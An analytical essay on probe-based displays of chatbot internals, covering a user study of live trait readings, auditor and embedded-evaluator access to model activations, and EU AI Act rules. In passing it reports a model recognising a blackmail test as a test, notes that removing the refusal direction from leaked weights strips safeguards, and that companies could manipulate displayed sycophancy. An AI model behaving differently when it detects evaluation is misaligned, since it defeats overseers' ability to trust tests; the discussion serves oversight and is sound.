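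Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to display the readings even though they would sometimes be wrong. They compared this to the screen in a Tesla, which shows the cars its software has detected nearby. At traffic lights the cars on the screen sometimes flicker or jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software is fallible. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can look out of the window to check the screen, while a chatbot's user can't directly see the model's internal state. A steady but wrong reading would therefore be hard to notice.

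In 2024, Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a version of the User Model display. It used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, and let them change those inferences. Participants reported greater transparency and a better experience, according to *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, who then tested a display of the System Model at MIT.

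### Live readings of six traits

Karny and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and chose six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic tone, sophistication and robotic manner. For each trait, they instructed the model to show either the trait or its opposite, and subtracted the average activation for the second set of replies from that for the first. The result is a trait vector v. During a conversation, the software takes the activation a at the last token of the user's message, from layer 11, and calculates

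s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A score of 1 means that the component of *a* along *v* is as long as *v*. The software then rescales the scores so that each trait runs from −1 to 1. It takes the reading before the model starts its reply, so the display can update immediately.

The participants were 246 English-speaking adults in the United States. Each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot instructed to be bold and willing to play any character. Before each conversation, they read the chatbot's instructions and rated, from −10 to +10, how strongly it would show each trait. They rated it again afterwards.

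Nobody saw any readings in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned the participants at random to three groups:

- 81 people saw only a list of the traits and their definitions.
- 85 saw a circular chart of the scores calculated from the chatbot's instructions, which never changed.
- 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and a signal marking the largest change.

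The main outcome was the difference between a participant's ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the model's average scores over the conversation:

error = √[(1/6) Σ (rating − score)²]

In the first session, the average error after the conversation was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing chatbot, or between 6 and 7 points on the original scale.

In the second session, the errors of people with either chart were 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those of people without one. If the errors in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random person with a chart would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60 per cent of the time. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the live chart than with the fixed one (p = 0.037), but not significantly smaller when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the start or end of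 the conversation. The charts helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

The charts also reduced the error by 0.49 standard deviations in the ratings people gave before the conversation. The chart was next to the rating form in that task, so the result mainly shows that people could read the chart.

### Whether the display made people more accurate

Karny and colleagues counted a rating as accurate if it matched the same scores that the charts displayed. People who saw the scores should do better by this measure even if the scores described the chatbot badly. The researchers reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not just copy one number. But someone who sees a score after every message can roughly average the scores.

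The evidence that the scores are right is also indirect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote instructions asking for each trait at ten levels of intensity, and the scores followed the requested levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This shows that the scores track the instructions, but the researchers did not check them against independent ratings of how empathetic or toxic the replies were.

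In the first session, the average gap between participants' ratings and the scores rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't form an accurate picture of a model from its output alone. Another explanation is that the scores don't measure what people mean by words such as "empathetic". If they did, ten minutes of reading the replies should have brought the ratings closer to the scores.

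One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the live chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The researchers counted this rating as a large error because the empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. But they also describe the replies as supportive on the surface. Without an independent judgement of the replies, it is unclear whether the participant's rating or the score was wrong.

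How the researchers made the empathy vector could explain such conflicts. To produce unempathetic replies, they told the model, for example, to be detached and focus only on facts. The vector may therefore partly measure whether a message calls for a factual answer. In another conversation, the empathy score dropped to −0.65 when the participant asked about retirement savings, a question most people would want answered factually. But that participant did find the chatbot uncaring, so the low score may have been right.

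The test would be more informative if independent judges rated the replies and some participants saw scores from a different conversation. If these mismatched scores changed people's ratings as much as the real ones did, the display would be influencing opinions without making them more accurate.

The charts also seemed to affect confidence. Over the study, people without a chart grew more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), and their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27 points. Neither rose significantly among people with a chart. The researchers infer that the charts tempered overconfidence. But a direct test of the difference between the groups would be stronger evidence than a significant change in only one of them, and the rise in confidence was only just significant.

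The study does not settle whether the public would trust such readings too much, because it measured trust in the chatbot rather than in the chart and never showed people a reading known to be wrong. Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations increased people's trust in AI. They also warn that a company could mislead users by lowering the sycophancy shown on the display.

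### Why auditors want internal access

Professional auditors are better placed than users to find out whether a reading is wrong, provided they can run the model and change its activations. This access lets them check a reading with shuffled labels, new kinds of text or interventions. If they receive only a company's decoded descriptions, they can't tell which details the decoder made up.

Internal access can also change how an auditor interprets good behaviour. In the blackmail test, an outside evaluator who could only send prompts and read replies would have seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 decline, but could not have suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested to find out whether this recognition affected its response.

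Selective reporting is another concern. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that although the company's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This matters a great deal for decoded descriptions because an audit can generate thousands of them, some false, and a reader who sees a few chosen examples can't judge how typical they are.

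Internal access would not by itself make evaluations reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Probes have the same weakness, since a probe that works in one setting may not work in another.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies worry that evaluators could take valuable information to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff watching the evaluators would also learn what they were testing, which could make surprise checks harder.

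Judging a model's risk can require information that a company regards as a trade secret. A complete record of activations shows how many layers a model has and how wide they are, so a company can't share it without revealing part of the architecture. The architecture can also matter for safety, as with GPT-6 Astra's looped transformers, which alarmed some safety experts.

Security is a stronger objection to giving away weights than to giving access to readings. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and alter it, for example by removing the direction associated with refusal. Evaluators could run their experiments on the developer's computers without holding a copy, but they would then depend on the developer's tools.

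Privacy is a problem whenever the readings come from real conversations, because a model may infer things that a user never stated. Viégas and Wattenberg were uneasy about displaying a user's inferred gender, or a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill, which some people would find insulting. Storing the activations also creates a risk, because someone could later train a new probe on them to look for a characteristic nobody had considered at the time.

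Keeping customer data away from evaluators reduces this risk, but it also limits what they can test. For example, an evaluator could look for signs that a model recognizes benchmarks as tests, but probably could not repeat Anthropic's comparison with real conversations, where such signs were much rarer.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. In a later passage, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. OpenAI soon made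 a similar commitment.

"Employee-like" is an imprecise standard, since employees of the same company can have very different access. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information such evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings.

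On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

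Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

None of these published terms mentions activations, probes or raw reasoning. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams use such readings, access equal to theirs should include them. Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks evaluating advanced models requires access to information about how they were trained and how their safeguards work. But an outsider can't tell whether METR's staff can apply their own probes to a model or only read the results of Anthropic's probes.

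Even the agreed access is more than most evaluators get. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Organisations at the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator at the third. Its earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports relied on more limited evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received, including a draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions.

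### Who chooses the evaluators and what they can publish

Access does little for the public if evaluators can't report what they find. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, although both had promised editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it asked to approve reports only from evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

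Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

Such redactions kept readers from checking all the evidence behind a November METR report on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR was investigating the pace of research, but evidence in a report based on a model's activations could be redacted in the same way, particularly if it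 revealed the architecture.

The companies also choose their evaluators. In September, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that same day. Accenture does not meet the letter's condition, because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

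All of this is voluntary. At the end of September, six companies promised at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the promise set no uniform rules on access. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that new legislation include embedded evaluators. By December, thezvi was arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers were withholding some of the full employee-like access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property.

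### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already imposes some binding duties, mostly on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The recorded events could be tool calls or decisions, but the article does not require a record of activations.

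Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover a system's accuracy, limitations and logging, as well as any technical features that help explain its output. A provider that offered a probe score for this purpose would have to tell deployers about it, but the article does not require providers to build one.

Article 86 also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. If a bank rejects a loan application based on a high-risk system's output, for example, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank does not have to describe the model's internal computation. Asking the model to write the explanation would be unwise because its account of its own method may be wrong.

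Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

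Some high-risk AI systems need approval from an independent certification body. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, that body can ask for access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, but only if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. It could then compute the model's activations itself.

The other provision, Article 92, covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. This wording is broad enough to cover activations, though it does not mention them. The Commission would have to ask for them specifically, and it would need experts who could determine whether a problem was in the probe or the model.
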